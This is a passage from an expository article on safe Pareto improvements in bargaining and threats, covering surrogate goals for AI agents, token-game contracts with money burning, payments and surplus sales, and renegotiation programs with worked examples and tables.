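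Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent that really has the new goal may want to remove it, because it exposes the agent to threats, or protect it with another surrogate goal. Baumann replies that the agent could be made to care about keeping its goals as they are. A commenter on his post doubted that such a rule would hold, because the agent would look for ways around it. The commenter preferred a surrogate event that occasionally happens naturally and takes little effort to prevent, so that the agent has a reason to keep caring about it. This makes the goal more stable but sacrifices a little non-interference.

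**Credibility.** Alice's choice of threat depends on whether she believes the agent really has the surrogate goal. If she thinks it is a bluff, she will threaten to advertise. Bob is then no worse off than before, because the agent keeps its original goals alongside the surrogate goal and still reacts to advertisements as it always did.

*Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* (Baumann, 2018) notes that credibility conflicts with non-interference. People often infer an agent's goals from its behavior. An agent that works hard to avoid bad publicity shows that it cares about it, but an agent with a dormant goal does nothing about burned money until somebody makes a threat. It could spend resources on the surrogate goal to prove that it cares, but dormancy was meant to prevent that waste. The conflict disappears if others can inspect an AI system's goals directly, a possibility discussed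 in a later section.

Sometimes people judge what would hurt an opponent by what hurts people in general, not by anything about that individual. In a fist fight, each side assumes that a punch in the face hurts, because it hurts everyone. If one fighter claims to mind a tap on the chest even more, the other will not believe it unless most people make the same claim and act on it.

A surrogate goal doesn't redirect a threat if one action can damage both it and the real goal. Someone who feared for her life and chose "prevent murder" as her surrogate goal would gain nothing, since a death threat would target both goals. Even when the goals are separate, a threatener who wants the largest possible threat might threaten both at once. Baumann therefore suggests a surrogate goal without an upper limit. If the surrogate goal treats a larger sphere as always worse, a threatener can make a bigger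 threat with a larger sphere and has less reason to add a death threat.

**Neutrality towards the threatener.** Adopting the goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive to the threatener. If threats become more attractive, Bob will face more of them and lose more when his agent gives in. If they become less attractive, threateners lose income and may punish Bob to discourage others from adopting such goals. They would target something he really cares about, since that could deter him while he is still deciding whether to adopt the goal.

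Neutrality is hard to maintain because circumstances change. For example, better mining could make platinum spheres cheap. The law may also treat the two threats differently, since a death threat is illegal and a threat to make a sphere may not be. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate that becomes easier or harder to threaten when the real goal does. Burning money does this to some extent. If advertising prices double, the agent can require Alice to burn twice as much for an equivalent threat.

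Some threats have no obvious harmless counterpart. A punch can knock its victim unconscious and end the fight, which a tap on the chest cannot. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a target could answer hostile advertisements with its own campaign, but it is unclear what the matching answer to burned money would be. A threat may also affect third parties. Baumann imagines relatives who all want the same person to live. If each adopts a different surrogate goal, a threat against one of those goals pressures only one relative, while a death threat pressures the whole family, so a threatener may still prefer the death threat. If they all share one surrogate goal, they have to agree on it, and some of them may gain by choosing a different one.

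Baumann also considers a surrogate goal that the target would secretly be glad to see thwarted. Bob's agent could be told to treat a $100 donation to Bob's favourite charity as a very bad outcome, so that Alice would do good by carrying out her threat. He considers this version particularly fragile.

### Why the surrogate threat must be slightly cheaper

The requirement that Alice's leverage stay the same can be stated without referring to what the agent wants. DiGiovanni, drawing on joint work with Mia Taylor and others, calls a target's policy concession-equivalent if, for every demand, the target is as likely to yield to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat that would be very slightly worse for the threatener to carry out. Such a policy does not require a broad change in the agent's preferences. Bob's agent could work out how it would respond to an advertising threat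 and respond to the burning threat in the same way, without having any reason to protect banknotes.

The slight difference in cost is needed because Alice is otherwise indifferent between the two threats. The agent in the original example treats $100 burned like $100 of advertising, so she might still threaten to advertise. Suppose instead that the agent treats $99 burned like $100 of advertising. Threatening to burn money then gives Alice the same chance of a concession and costs her a dollar less if she has to carry out the threat. At a 60% chance of concession, her expected gain rises from $140 to $140.40, so she prefers the burning threat, and both sides are better off.

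DiGiovanni calls a policy α-concession-equivalent if carrying out the default threat would be α times as bad for the threatener as carrying out the surrogate threat that gets the same response. Here α is 100/99. If Alice is not sure that the agent will take burned money seriously, Bob may need a larger α to make up for her risk. Because conflict is now slightly less bad for Alice, she may also demand slightly more. DiGiovanni expects the increase in her demands to be very small when α is close to 1, and calls the arrangement an approximate SPI.

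Bob could also draw threats to the surrogate goal by making his agent less willing to yield to default threats. But Oesterheld and colleagues point out that if Alice overlooks the surrogate goal, perhaps through incompetence, and threatens to advertise anyway, the agent will resist more than Bob originally wanted, and Bob may suffer the advertisements as a result.

### When only the threatener knows its costs

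A one-dollar advantage is enough only if Bob knows what each threat would cost Alice, and she usually knows more about this than he does. If a friend will run the campaign for $80, Alice will still threaten to advertise, because burning money would cost her $99. If she privately expects the advertisements to bring a lawsuit costing another $50, burning money is much cheaper for her, so she can press Bob harder. Bob could have his agent treat $70 burned like $100 of advertising, and Alice would then threaten to burn money even if she has the helpful friend. But this would also make threats cheaper for every other rival he might face.

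Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, studies this trade-off with a simple model. Initially, the target has no surrogate goal and either gives in and pays *R*, or refuses. After a refusal, the threatener either does nothing or carries out the threat, in which case the target loses *T* and the threatener loses *C*. If everyone knows that *C* is positive, the threatener has no reason to carry out the threat after a refusal, so the target always refuses.

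Threats can work if the target is unsure whether the threatener would follow through. Carrying out a threat might, for instance, protect a reputation worth more than what the threatener loses by acting. Let θ be the threatener's payoff from carrying out the threat, known only to the threatener. The threatener will follow through if θ is at least zero, so the target should give in if *R* is less than *T* times the probability that θ ≥ 0. With Bob's earlier figures, his agent should give in if it thinks Alice is more than 30% likely to follow through. If the chance is 20%, the agent should refuse, but the advertisements will still run one time in five.

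Now add a surrogate goal that the threatener fully believes in. The threatener's payoff is θ<sub>O</sub> from carrying out a threat against the original goal and θ<sub>S</sub> from carrying out one against the surrogate. It chooses the surrogate whenever θ<sub>S</sub> is larger. If *p* is the probability that the threatener carries out the threat, the target gains

*p* × *T* × P(θ<sub>S</sub> > θ<sub>O</sub>).

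The target also loses some bargaining power. To estimate how much, Baumann assumes that the parties settle on the Nash bargaining solution, and that without a settlement the target and threatener would get −*kT* and −*kC*, where *k* measures the threat's credibility from 0 to 1. If the target pays *R* instead, it gains *kT* − *R* and the threatener gains *kC* + *R*. The Nash solution maximizes the product of these gains, which gives *R* = *k*(*T* − *C*)/2, so every dollar off the threatener's cost raises the payment by *k*/2 dollars. When the surrogate threat is cheaper, the target pays *k*(θ<sub>S</sub> − θ<sub>O</sub>)/2 more.

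In Baumann's example, θ<sub>O</sub> and θ<sub>S</sub> follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and μ is the average cost advantage of the surrogate threat. If *T* is 10, *p* is 0.1 and *k* is 0.5, his formulas give these results:

| μ | Chance that the surrogate draws the threat | Gain to target | Bargaining loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.36 |
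| 1 | 76% | 0.76 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.51 | 0.41 |

The target loses something even when μ is 0, because the threatener can now choose between two threats and picks the one with the lower cost. The target gains on balance when μ rises from 0 to 1, but loses on balance when it rises to 2. If *T* were 1 instead of 10, the gains would be a tenth as large, and the target would be better off without the surrogate goal at all three values of μ. Making the surrogate much less attractive would not help much, because the threatener would then rarely threaten it. The case for surrogate goals is therefore strongest when the threatened harm is very large compared with the uncertainty about the threatener's costs.

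The exact figures are only a rough guide. Baumann calls the choice of what happens without a settlement debatable, and the model keeps *p* fixed, although a threatener who loses little by carrying out the surrogate threat will presumably do so more often. But the trade-off affects whether a surrogate goal counts as safe. If the parties would have settled anyway, a target with a surrogate goal may give up more in the settlement. It can still come out ahead on average, but an SPI is supposed never to leave it worse off.

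This problem arises because one side has private information. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) separately models the case in which both sides are unsure about each other but know how unsure they are.

### Refusing every threat

Bob could instead commit his agent never to give in to any threat. If Alice believes this, she has nothing to gain from threatening him, so he keeps the market and avoids the advertisements. When refusal works, it is better for him than the surrogate goal, because he loses nothing instead of an expected $180.

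However, the commitment costs Alice the $140 she expected to gain, so she has a reason to punish it or to make a commitment of her own. Suppose she binds herself to run the advertisements if Bob stays in the market. If the two commitments cross, as the final offers do in Schelling's example of bargaining by post, Bob loses $1,000 and Alice loses $100.

Each side could include an escape clause, committing itself unless it finds that the other has made an incompatible commitment. DiGiovanni doubts that this would be enough, because each side may fear that the other will exploit the clause by committing to a high demand. Both may then leave it out.

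A surrogate goal avoids part of this problem because it takes nothing from Alice. Bob also does not have to work out how strong her position is. He would have to if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone, because the sum would need to reflect what she could otherwise expect to get from him.

Bob can also combine the two policies. An agent that refuses every threat responds the same way to threats of burning and advertising, so it is already concession-equivalent. If Alice knows that Bob responds to both threats the same way, but not that he always refuses, she still has a reason to commit to the cheaper threat of burning $99. If she does and Bob refuses, she loses $99 and he loses nothing. Baumann does not rule out firm refusal, but suggests that a target adopt the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing falls on the surrogate.

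## Which contracts make safe improvements possible in more situations?

A surrogate goal protects Bob only if Alice believes that his agent holds it. The new instructions in the Demand Game have a similar weakness. If Bobbesia's commission secretly ignored the artificial penalty for a clash, it would always demand the desert. Aliceland could not prove a breach, because it would see only an unarmed leader making a claim, which the agreement allows.

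Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, therefore look for SPIs that need only "ex post verifiable" commitments, which are promises about behaviour that the other parties or an outside observer can check from the play itself. A promise to leave the army at home qualifies, unlike a promise to care about a penalty. Courts can enforce verifiable promises through contracts, and a party that values its reputation has a reason to keep them. Outside enforcement seems to need something close to verifiability, since nobody can punish a breach they can't detect. Controlling a representative's goals requires seeing how the representative decides, which is sometimes possible but seems out of reach when the disputants make the decisions in their own minds. With verifiable promises, the disputants can also do without representatives and play the modified game themselves.

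For AI agents, contracts may matter more than reputation. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) notes that people can start and end AI agents at will, so the agents may lack the stable reputation that would make their promises believable without a contract.

The simplest verifiable promise is to give up certain actions, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld call disarmament. Disarmament alone often changes the incentives among the remaining actions, as disarming the commissions would in the Demand Game. A more flexible promise is to make one's action depend on what one would have done by default. If all parties could credibly reveal their defaults, they could replace a crash with something better and leave every other result unchanged. But few parties can prove what they would have done. The paper's examples of those who could are a player who plans to copy a public figure's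 strategy and one who plans to follow the advice of a forthcoming paper.

### Token games

In a token game, the parties first commit to a contract that assigns particular real actions to each combination of symbolic moves, and then they choose their moves. For example, each party writes a word on a slip of paper, and both reveal their slips at the same time. The words have consequences only because of the contract. An observer can read the slips and check that the parties take the actions the contract assigns. If the contract calls for a lottery, the parties can use public random numbers or a cryptographic coin toss.

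Oesterheld and Conitzer had earlier described token games, in which the principals also choose how their representatives value the symbolic outcomes. In Chicken, the representatives could value mutual daring at −9, while the contract turned it into mutual swerving, which is worth 3 to each principal. This removes the crash and changes nothing else, but the principals must again be able to control their representatives' goals.

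In the version that needs only verifiable promises, the players value each symbolic outcome by the real payoff it leads to. If they both swerved whenever they both wrote "Dare", each would always write "Dare", and a player who would have won 5 in the original game would get only 3. To prevent this, the new game must be isomorphic to the original, so each player's payoff *v* must become *mv* + *b*, where *m* is positive and both *m* and *b* are the same for that player in every cell.

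Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example is a dispute over a seaway that melting ice has opened between two countries. Each country can claim the whole seaway or only the part that had been unclaimed ice, and can do so with its navy or by announcement. Claiming the whole seaway is a strictly dominated choice, so by default both claim only the disputed part. The contract changes the results as follows:

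| Symbolic moves | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the countries then do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 | With probability 1/5, both announce a claim to the disputed part; otherwise a fair draw decides who wins the whole seaway |
| Only A sends its navy | 5, 0 | 5, 2 | A lottery gives the whole seaway to A with probability 2/3 and to B with probability 1/3 |
| Only B sends its navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 | The same lottery with the odds reversed |
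| Both send navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 | A fair coin decides whether they fight over the disputed part or both announce a claim to it |

Every default payoff *v* has become 0.6*v* + 2. (The paper prints −5.5 for the last row, but its formula gives −4.) The improvement is possible because control of the whole seaway is worth 8 to the winner and −1 to the loser, a total of 7. The default outcomes total at most 5. The countries would never reach whole-seaway control by themselves, but the contract can use it. The contract also keeps some real war, because sending both navies must remain a bad result.

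This method fails when two or more different default outcomes are already efficient. An outcome is efficient if no lottery can improve on it for both players, so its payoffs have to stay the same. With two such outcomes, each player has two payoffs that cannot change. A straight-line function that leaves two payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, so there is no SPI. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that, for two players, a token game with lotteries can always provide an SPI when no default outcome is efficient and never when two or more different ones are. With exactly one, it depends on the game. In ordinary Chicken, (5, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 5) are all efficient, so token games alone cannot provide an SPI.

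A computer can find these contracts quickly, whereas finding SPIs that change representatives' goals is NP-complete. But the payoff table must remain accurate once the parties can coordinate. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that drivers in Chicken may win admiration because they accept a serious risk. They might not win it by writing "Dare" on a slip of paper, in which case the original payoffs would no longer apply.

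### Burning money

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, the later paper by Sauerberg and Oesterheld, adds three powers to token games. Its opening example is Chicken with Concede, which gives player 2 a third action:

| | Player 2 Dares | Player 2 Swerves | Player 2 Concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 Dares** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Player 1 Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

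Player 2 always does better by playing Swerve than Concede, so by default the players face ordinary Chicken. A contract can still call for Concede, which raises the highest available total payoff from 6 to 8. Among the default outcomes, only (1, 5) is now efficient.

Token games alone still fail here. The outcome (1, 5) has to stay where it is, which fixes player 1's payoff of 1 and player 2's payoff of 5. Player 1's other default payoffs lie on both sides of 1, so stretching or squeezing them around 1 would make some of them worse. All of player 1's payoffs must therefore stay the same. Player 2's best payoff is 5, so the contract could move player 2's other payoffs up towards it. But when both players dare, player 1 has to end up with −9, and the only real outcome that bad is the crash, which also gives player 2 −9, so player 2's payoff can't rise there.

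The first new power, burning money, removes this obstacle by letting the players bind themselves to destroy something they value. After mutual daring, for instance, both could really swerve for (3, 3), and then player 1 could destroy 12 and player 2 could destroy 8.5, which leaves (−9, −5.5). If the same rule turns each of player 2's other default payoffs *v* into 0.75*v* + 1.25, the remaining outcomes become (5, 2), (3, 3.5) and (1, 5). The game keeps its structure, player 1's payoffs stay the same, and player 2 gains in three cases out of four.

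In general, a two-player game has an SPI of this type in two situations. In the first, no default outcome is efficient. In the second, exactly one efficient payoff pair can arise by default, and it gives some player their best default payoff when they could also have received a lower one. Where a plain token game cannot provide an SPI, adding money burning can benefit only one of the two players.

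### Payments between the parties

The second power is to pay each other. Sauerberg and Oesterheld assume that payments lose nothing on the way and that no party runs out of money. The parties can then divide the total from any outcome as they like, and in Chicken with Concede a contract can improve both players' payoffs. Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5:

| Symbolic moves | Default payoffs | New payoffs | What the players then do |
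|---|---|---|---|
| Both Dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 | Crash with probability 5/12, otherwise both Swerve |
| Only player 1 Dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 | Player 1 Dares, player 2 Concedes, player 1 pays 3 |
| Only player 2 Dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 | Player 1 Dares, player 2 Concedes, player 1 pays 5 |
| Both Swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 | Player 1 Dares, player 2 Concedes, player 1 pays 4 |

In the second row, for example, the real actions give 8 points to player 1 and none to player 2. Player 1 hands over 3 and keeps 5, which is what player 1 would have got by winning in the default case. Player 2 gets 3 instead of 1.

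As in the Demand Game, very confident players can accept this contract. If each plans to Dare and thinks there is only a 5% chance that the other will, the contract raises each player's expected payoff from 4.3 to 4.65.

In the first row, the contract leaves the players with −4 between them after mutual daring, even though they could have Dared and Conceded for a total of 8. They can't keep the other 12 points, because that would change what they write. If they split the 8 equally, a player who writes "Dare" would get 4 against "Dare" and 5 against "Swerve", while a player who writes "Swerve" would get 3 and 4. Both would always write "Dare", and a player who would have won 5 would get 4. Giving the surplus to a charity that both players care about would create the same problem, because they would value that too.

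They also cannot soften the penalty further while treating both players alike. If *m* were less than 0.5, a loser's payoff of 1 would have to rise above 3, because a winner's payoff of 5 could not fall. The two payoffs would then have to total more than 8.

A contract with payments can always provide an SPI when no default outcome reaches the highest total payoff available. That is the case here, since the players' payoffs in each default outcome add up to at most 6. If some default outcomes do reach the highest total, the contract can provide an SPI only if some player gets the same payoff in all of those outcomes. This payoff must be that player's best or worst default payoff, and the player must have at least one other default payoff.

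The second possibility doesn't require an unused action like Concede. Suppose player 1 gets 6 rather than 5 from winning ordinary Chicken. Then (6, 1) alone has the highest total, 7, and 6 is player 1's best payoff. The contract can change each of player 1's payoffs *v* to 0.8*v* + 1.2, which turns −9 into −6, 1 into 2 and 3 into 3.6, and leave player 2's payoffs the same. But payments between the players cannot help in the original, symmetric Chicken, because three outcomes share the highest total of 6 and each player gets a different payoff in each of them.

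### Selling the surplus to an outsider

The players can't keep the surplus after a clash, but they can sell the right to it before they play. In symmetric Chicken, suppose they agree that both will actually swerve, whatever they write on their slips. They then make payments that leave each with the payoff that the moves on the slips would have given by default. If only player 1 wrote "Dare", player 2 pays player 1 two points, which turns (3, 3) into (5, 1). If both wrote "Dare", each pays 12 points to the holder of a security they sold beforehand, and each ends with −9.

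The security pays 24 if both players write "Dare" and nothing otherwise. In the equilibrium where each player writes "Dare" with probability 1/6, it is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3 on average. If an outsider buys it at that price and the players split the money equally, each gains 1/3 in every possible case. Their expected total rises from 16/3 to 6, the highest the game allows. The players never crash, because if both write "Dare", they only owe the outsider 24.

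Two drivers who are both certain of winning would gladly sell the security, since each would regard it as worthless. The buyer, though, needs to believe that a clash is possible. A buyer who puts the chance of a clash at 1% would pay no more than 0.24, which would give each player 0.12. The buyer is making an ordinary bet, with no guarantee of a gain. Sauerberg and Oesterheld compare the security to insurance in reverse, because the players receive a fixed sum at the start and pay out when things go badly. If no outsider is willing to bet, two pairs of players can each promise their surplus to the other pair. Each pair then gains whenever the other falls short of the highest total.

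This works in nearly every game if there is a willing buyer. It fails only when all the default outcomes have the same total payoff and no outcome involving actions the players would never take has a higher one. If the buyer pays the full expected value of the security, then by the buyer's estimate of the odds, the players' expected total payoff equals the highest total in the game.

The sale must not alter how the players bargain, which requires three assumptions:

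- Apart from the token game itself, the players make no commitments before the sale. Otherwise they could raise the price by binding themselves to Dare more often.
- The buyer has no contact with the players except to buy the security. A buyer who stands to collect 24 from a clash has a strong motive to provoke one.
- The players learn nothing from the price. A high price would suggest that the buyer expects a clash, and this might persuade one of them to swerve. An escrow agent can hold the money and keep the amount secret until the players have finished.

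The second assumption is hard to guarantee in a dispute between states or large firms, where an investor may have many ways to influence events. The players must also be able to pay. If mutual daring stands for a war, the debt must be as bad for each side as the war would have been, and a party that owes that much may be unable or unwilling to pay.

### How often each contract helps

To compare these contracts, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 by 3 to 9 by 9, 350,000 in all. They drew every payoff independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. For each game, they deleted the strictly dominated actions and searched for the SPI with the largest expected gain in the players' total payoff, treating all remaining outcomes as equally likely. The experiment left out sales to outsiders, which the theory already covers.

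For comparison, it included fixed deals, in which the parties agree on a single outcome or lottery that is at least as good for both as anything they might reach by default. It also included contracts that give representatives new goals, as in the Demand Game. In one version of these, a representative can treat copies of the same action as separate actions. The average gains below include the games in which no SPI exists:

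| Type of contract | Games with an SPI | Games with an SPI that benefits both | Average gain in total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed deal | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0.044 |
| Fixed deal with payments | 10.1% | 10.1% | 0.050 |
| Token game | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.046 |
| Token game with money burning | 10.6% | 8.0% | 0.049 |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 13.3% | 0.151 |
| New goals | 6.4% | 6.4% | 0.042 |
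| New goals with copied actions | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.048 |
| New goals with payments | 12.1% | 12.1% | 0.053 |

Token games with payments provide an SPI far more often than the other contracts, and their average gain is far larger. But in 33% of all games, or 71% of those where they provide an SPI, they can strictly benefit only one player. The other player has no positive reason to sign, and the player who benefits can't safely offer a fixed fee for a signature, because the fee would turn the outcome that the contract leaves unchanged into a loss. Token games with payments can benefit both players in 13.3% of games, only slightly more than the 12.1% for new goals with payments. Plain token games add little to what a fixed deal could achieve.

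If players also never use an action that is strictly worse than some lottery over their other actions, SPIs become more common under every type of contract. The relative increase ranges from 11% for token games with payments to 54% for token games with money burning. Drawing the payoffs from a normal distribution instead of a uniform one gave similar results.

Payments also make it harder to agree on which SPI to use, because they let the players shift gains from one to the other, and the players may disagree about the split. Among the games in which both players can gain from a plain token game, the players have the same favourite SPI in about 61%. With payments, that falls to about 37%. For contracts that give representatives new goals, it falls from 97% to 39%.

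Where the players' favourite SPIs differ, Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how much a player would gain from the other's favourite, as a share of the most that the player could gain from any SPI. Adding payments lowers the average share from 15% to 9% in plain token games, and from 46% to 7% with new goals. If the players compromise on the Nash bargaining solution, each gets 68% of its largest possible gain in token games without payments and 62% with them. Payments can increase the largest possible gain, so a smaller share need not mean a smaller gain. The calculation assumes that each side knows what every SPI is worth to the other, but in practice an SPI's worth depends on what each side privately expects to happen by default.

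The percentages come from games with random payoffs, so they don't estimate how often such contracts would help in real disputes. *GUARD*, a 2025 framework for building realistic test games, warns that programs that search for equilibria can find random games easier to solve than real ones, because random games often have equilibria that use very few actions. Random payoffs also affect the search for SPIs. In a real conflict, one party's gain is often the other's loss, and a few outcomes are disastrous for both. Drawing payoffs independently between 0 and 1 doesn't build in either feature.

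Ties for the highest total also matter. Two outcomes in a random game almost never have the same total, so when the highest total can arise by default, only one outcome produces it. Payments then require only that this outcome be the best or worst default result for at least one player. But when parties divide a fixed prize, many divisions can share the highest total, as three outcomes do in symmetric Chicken. If no unused action offers a higher total, payments between the parties cannot provide an SPI, and the parties would need an outside buyer.

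## Would a self-interested party sign?

By definition, no party loses if all of them adopt an SPI, but each party may still not want to, because it usually has to decide before it knows what the others will do. DiGiovanni lists three ways the decision could turn out badly. A counterpart that adopts the same SPI may demand more than it otherwise would have. A counterpart that refuses the SPI may also demand more, because it knows the other party is willing to soften conflicts. And a counterpart may insist on a different SPI, which gives the parties something new to fight over.

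### Renegotiation programs

The most detailed answer so far concerns the renegotiation programs mentioned earlier, which propose a less harmful outcome if bargaining ends in conflict. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a more powerful successor, and each submits a program to a central server. A is inclined to demand a 50% share for its own values whatever B does. B is inclined to demand 80% and to trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Each system can wrap its original program in a renegotiation program, which runs as follows:

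1. Read the other side's program. If it is not a renegotiation program, act as the original program would have acted against it.
2. If it is one, work out what the two original programs would have done against each other.
3. Look up the outcome that each renegotiation program proposes in place of that result. If the proposals match, carry out this side's part of the new outcome.
4. If the proposals differ, carry out this side's part of the original result.

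When both systems do this, step 2 shows that A would hold out for 50% and B for 80%, and that B would then trigger the device. In step 3, both programs propose that each side attempt a takeover without doomsday devices. This is still a conflict, but both sides prefer it to the device being triggered.

If B had submitted its original program, A's program would have stopped at step 1 and demanded 50%, and B would have triggered the device, just as if A had never added the clause. The clause also doesn't change the demands, since A asks for 50% and B for 80% whether or not the other side renegotiates. Because step 2 runs only the original programs, the two renegotiation programs don't simulate each other endlessly.

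### Simulated wars and weighted lotteries

The fallback can be anything that both sides prefer to the original result. In a dispute that would end in war, the parties could bargain as before and, if they fail to agree, simulate the war and honour the simulated outcome. They could also hold a lottery that gives each side the same chance of winning the prize as war would. If one state has a four in five chance of winning, then on Fearon's figures, fighting is worth 70 to it and 10 to its opponent, while the lottery is worth 80 and 20. The stronger state keeps its advantage, and each side gets 10 more than it would from fighting.

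The lottery works only if both sides agree on the odds, as Macé and colleagues note. Like a fixed split, it cannot satisfy two states that are each certain of victory. Both might accept a simulation, since each would expect to win it, but they would have to trust it to reproduce the real war. An accurate simulation may also require military secrets. Whether the states use a lottery or a simulation, the commitment must be binding. A weaker state that loses the lottery gets nothing, so it would rather fight a real war, which is still worth 10 to it. Historical contests between champions, covered in a later section, had the same problem.

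### When is the clause worth adding?

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this question without assuming that the players reach a Nash equilibrium. Each player has beliefs about which programs the other might submit, in the form of probabilities that can be badly wrong, and picks the program with the highest expected payoff given those beliefs. The players' programs and beliefs together form a subjective equilibrium.

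One example is the Scheduling Game, in which two AI assistants each choose one of three slots for their principals to meet. If they choose different slots, the principals don't meet and both players get 0. A meeting in slot 1 is worth 3 to player 1 and 1 to player 2, and slot 2 reverses these payoffs. A meeting in slot 3 is worth 1 to each.

The assistants can read each other's programs and still fail to agree. Suppose player 1 thinks player 2 may have submitted a program that chooses slot 2 unless it faces "always slot 1", in which case it chooses slot 1. Against that program, "always slot 1" earns 3 and every other program earns at most 1. If the only other possibility is that player 2 submitted "always slot 2", player 1 should submit "always slot 1" whenever it puts the chance of the first program above one third. If player 2 reasons the same way, player 1 submits "always slot 1", player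 2 submits "always slot 2", and no meeting takes place.

Suppose each player considers adding a clause that replaces any mismatch with slot 3. If the other program doesn't renegotiate, the player's program acts as before. If the other program renegotiates but proposes something different, both players fall back on their original programs. If the proposals match, both players do at least as well as before, and in the Scheduling Game each gets 1 instead of 0 when they would have mismatched. The clause therefore never lowers the player's payoff against any program the player considers possible.

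The first two cases assume that if the other program doesn't renegotiate with a renegotiation program, it treats that program exactly as it would have treated the original program inside it. DiGiovanni and colleagues think it implausible that anyone would do otherwise, since the two programs would behave identically towards that opponent. The proof holds only if a player is certain that this assumption is true.

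The preference is also weak, because a player who is sure that nobody else renegotiates gains nothing from the clause. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore assume that indifferent players choose to renegotiate. This is reasonable if adding the clause has no downside. If writing, checking or disclosing the program does have a downside, a player will add the clause only if they believe there is a real chance the other side will propose the same thing.

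### Agreeing on which improvement to use

That chance may be small. Macé and colleagues mention a dispute in which each side accepts only its own lottery. For illustration, suppose state A would win a war with probability 0.55, and fighting is worth 45 to A and 35 to B. A proposes a lottery with those odds, worth 55 to A and 45 to B. B proposes a fair coin toss, worth 50 to each. Either proposal is better than war for both states, but the two don't match, so the states fight.

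Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem. They suggest that a player could accept whatever SPI the other side demands, as long as no further SPI would improve on it. This avoids the fight if one side is willing to accommodate the other, but it doesn't settle which side should, and the side making the demand may take most of the gain.

DiGiovanni and colleagues instead let each program submit a set of outcomes it would accept. In the example, A could accept every outcome that is at least as good as war for both states and gives B no more than 45. B could accept every such outcome that gives A no more than 50. The best outcome in both sets gives 50 to A and 45 to B, which the states could reach by dividing 95 and destroying 5. Together they lose 5, instead of the 20 they would lose in a war. A also has not given up its favourite lottery. If B turns out to accept outcomes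 that give A as much as 55, A's set lets it collect the full 55.

When the sets share several efficient outcomes, the programs need a rule for picking one. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that choosing this rule does not create another bargaining problem, because a player who dislikes the rule can submit a narrower set to compensate. The players could reach the same outcomes under any rule. They still have to use the same rule, much as they have to write their programs in a language both can read, but neither has a reason to hold out for a particular rule.

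### The payoff each player is assured

Offering a set makes agreement more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The main theorem identifies a minimum that the players can secure by first agreeing only on the rule. Macé and colleagues illustrate the theorem with the Costly War game, in which Aliceland and Bobbesia can divide a territory worth 100 or fight a war that reduces each side's payoff by 50.

On a graph with Aliceland's payoff on the horizontal axis and Bobbesia's on the vertical axis, the possible outcomes, including lotteries, form a triangle. War is the bottom left corner, at (−50, −50). The other corners are (100, 0), where Aliceland gets the whole territory, and (0, 100), where Bobbesia gets it. The efficient outcomes are those on the side joining these two corners. Each country's least preferred efficient outcome is the one where the other gets the whole territory, which gives it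 a payoff of 0. Combining these two payoffs gives the point (0, 0), which is inside the triangle. The countries could reach it by tossing a coin between war and an equal split.

This point is called the Pareto meet minimum, a term from the economist Matthew Rabin, who studied players that talk before a game. He showed that they get at least the payoffs at this point if they know each other's strategies exactly, but may not if they know less. The players in DiGiovanni and colleagues' model don't know each other's strategies in advance, so conditional commitments are meant to guarantee these payoffs instead.

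Suppose that even in renegotiation, each country accepts only outcomes that give it at least 70. Their sets of acceptable outcomes don't overlap, so they fight. Aliceland considers adding every outcome that gives Bobbesia exactly 0 and Aliceland 0 or more, which is the horizontal line from (0, 0) to (100, 0). Bobbesia considers adding the vertical line from (0, 0) to (0, 100). If only one country does this, the sets still don't overlap and they still fight. If both do, the lines cross at (0, 0), and each country ends up 50 better off than if they had fought.

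In general, let *m*<sub>i</sub> be player *i*'s payoff at the Pareto meet minimum and let **a** be the outcome that the player's program would otherwise have reached against a given opponent. Player *i* adds all outcomes **b** for which

*u*<sub>i</sub>(**b**) ≥ max(*m*<sub>i</sub>, *u*<sub>i</sub>(**a**)) and *u*<sub>j</sub>(**b**) = max(*m*<sub>j</sub>, *u*<sub>j</sub>(**a**)).

Neither player does worse in any of these outcomes than in **a**. The opponent's payoff rises only to the minimum, and stays the same if it is already there.

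The additions have to depend on the opponent's program. Suppose Aliceland would otherwise have secured (40, −20), which favors Aliceland but is still better than war for both. If Aliceland added (0, 0) to every set it offers, Bobbesia's set might contain both points, and the rule might pick (0, 0), leaving Aliceland 40 worse off. Under the formula, Aliceland adds only outcomes that give it at least 40 and Bobbesia 0.

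If a player's opponent accepts none of the added outcomes, they make no difference. If the opponent accepts some of them and there was no agreement before, both players end up at least as well off. If there was already an agreement, the rule for choosing an outcome has to ensure that the new choice is no worse for either player than the old one. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume it does, which is plausible because every added outcome is at least as good for both players as the old agreement. They also assume that the opponent won't respond to the additions by withdrawing outcomes it would otherwise have accepted.

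Under these assumptions, no player expects to lose by adding the outcomes. If indifferent players choose the larger set, everyone gets at least the Pareto meet minimum.

How much this helps depends on how bad the conflict would have been. The table applies the theorem to four games:

| Game | Payoffs from conflict | Pareto meet minimum | Payoffs the theorem assures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling Game | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
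| Costly War | −50, −50 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
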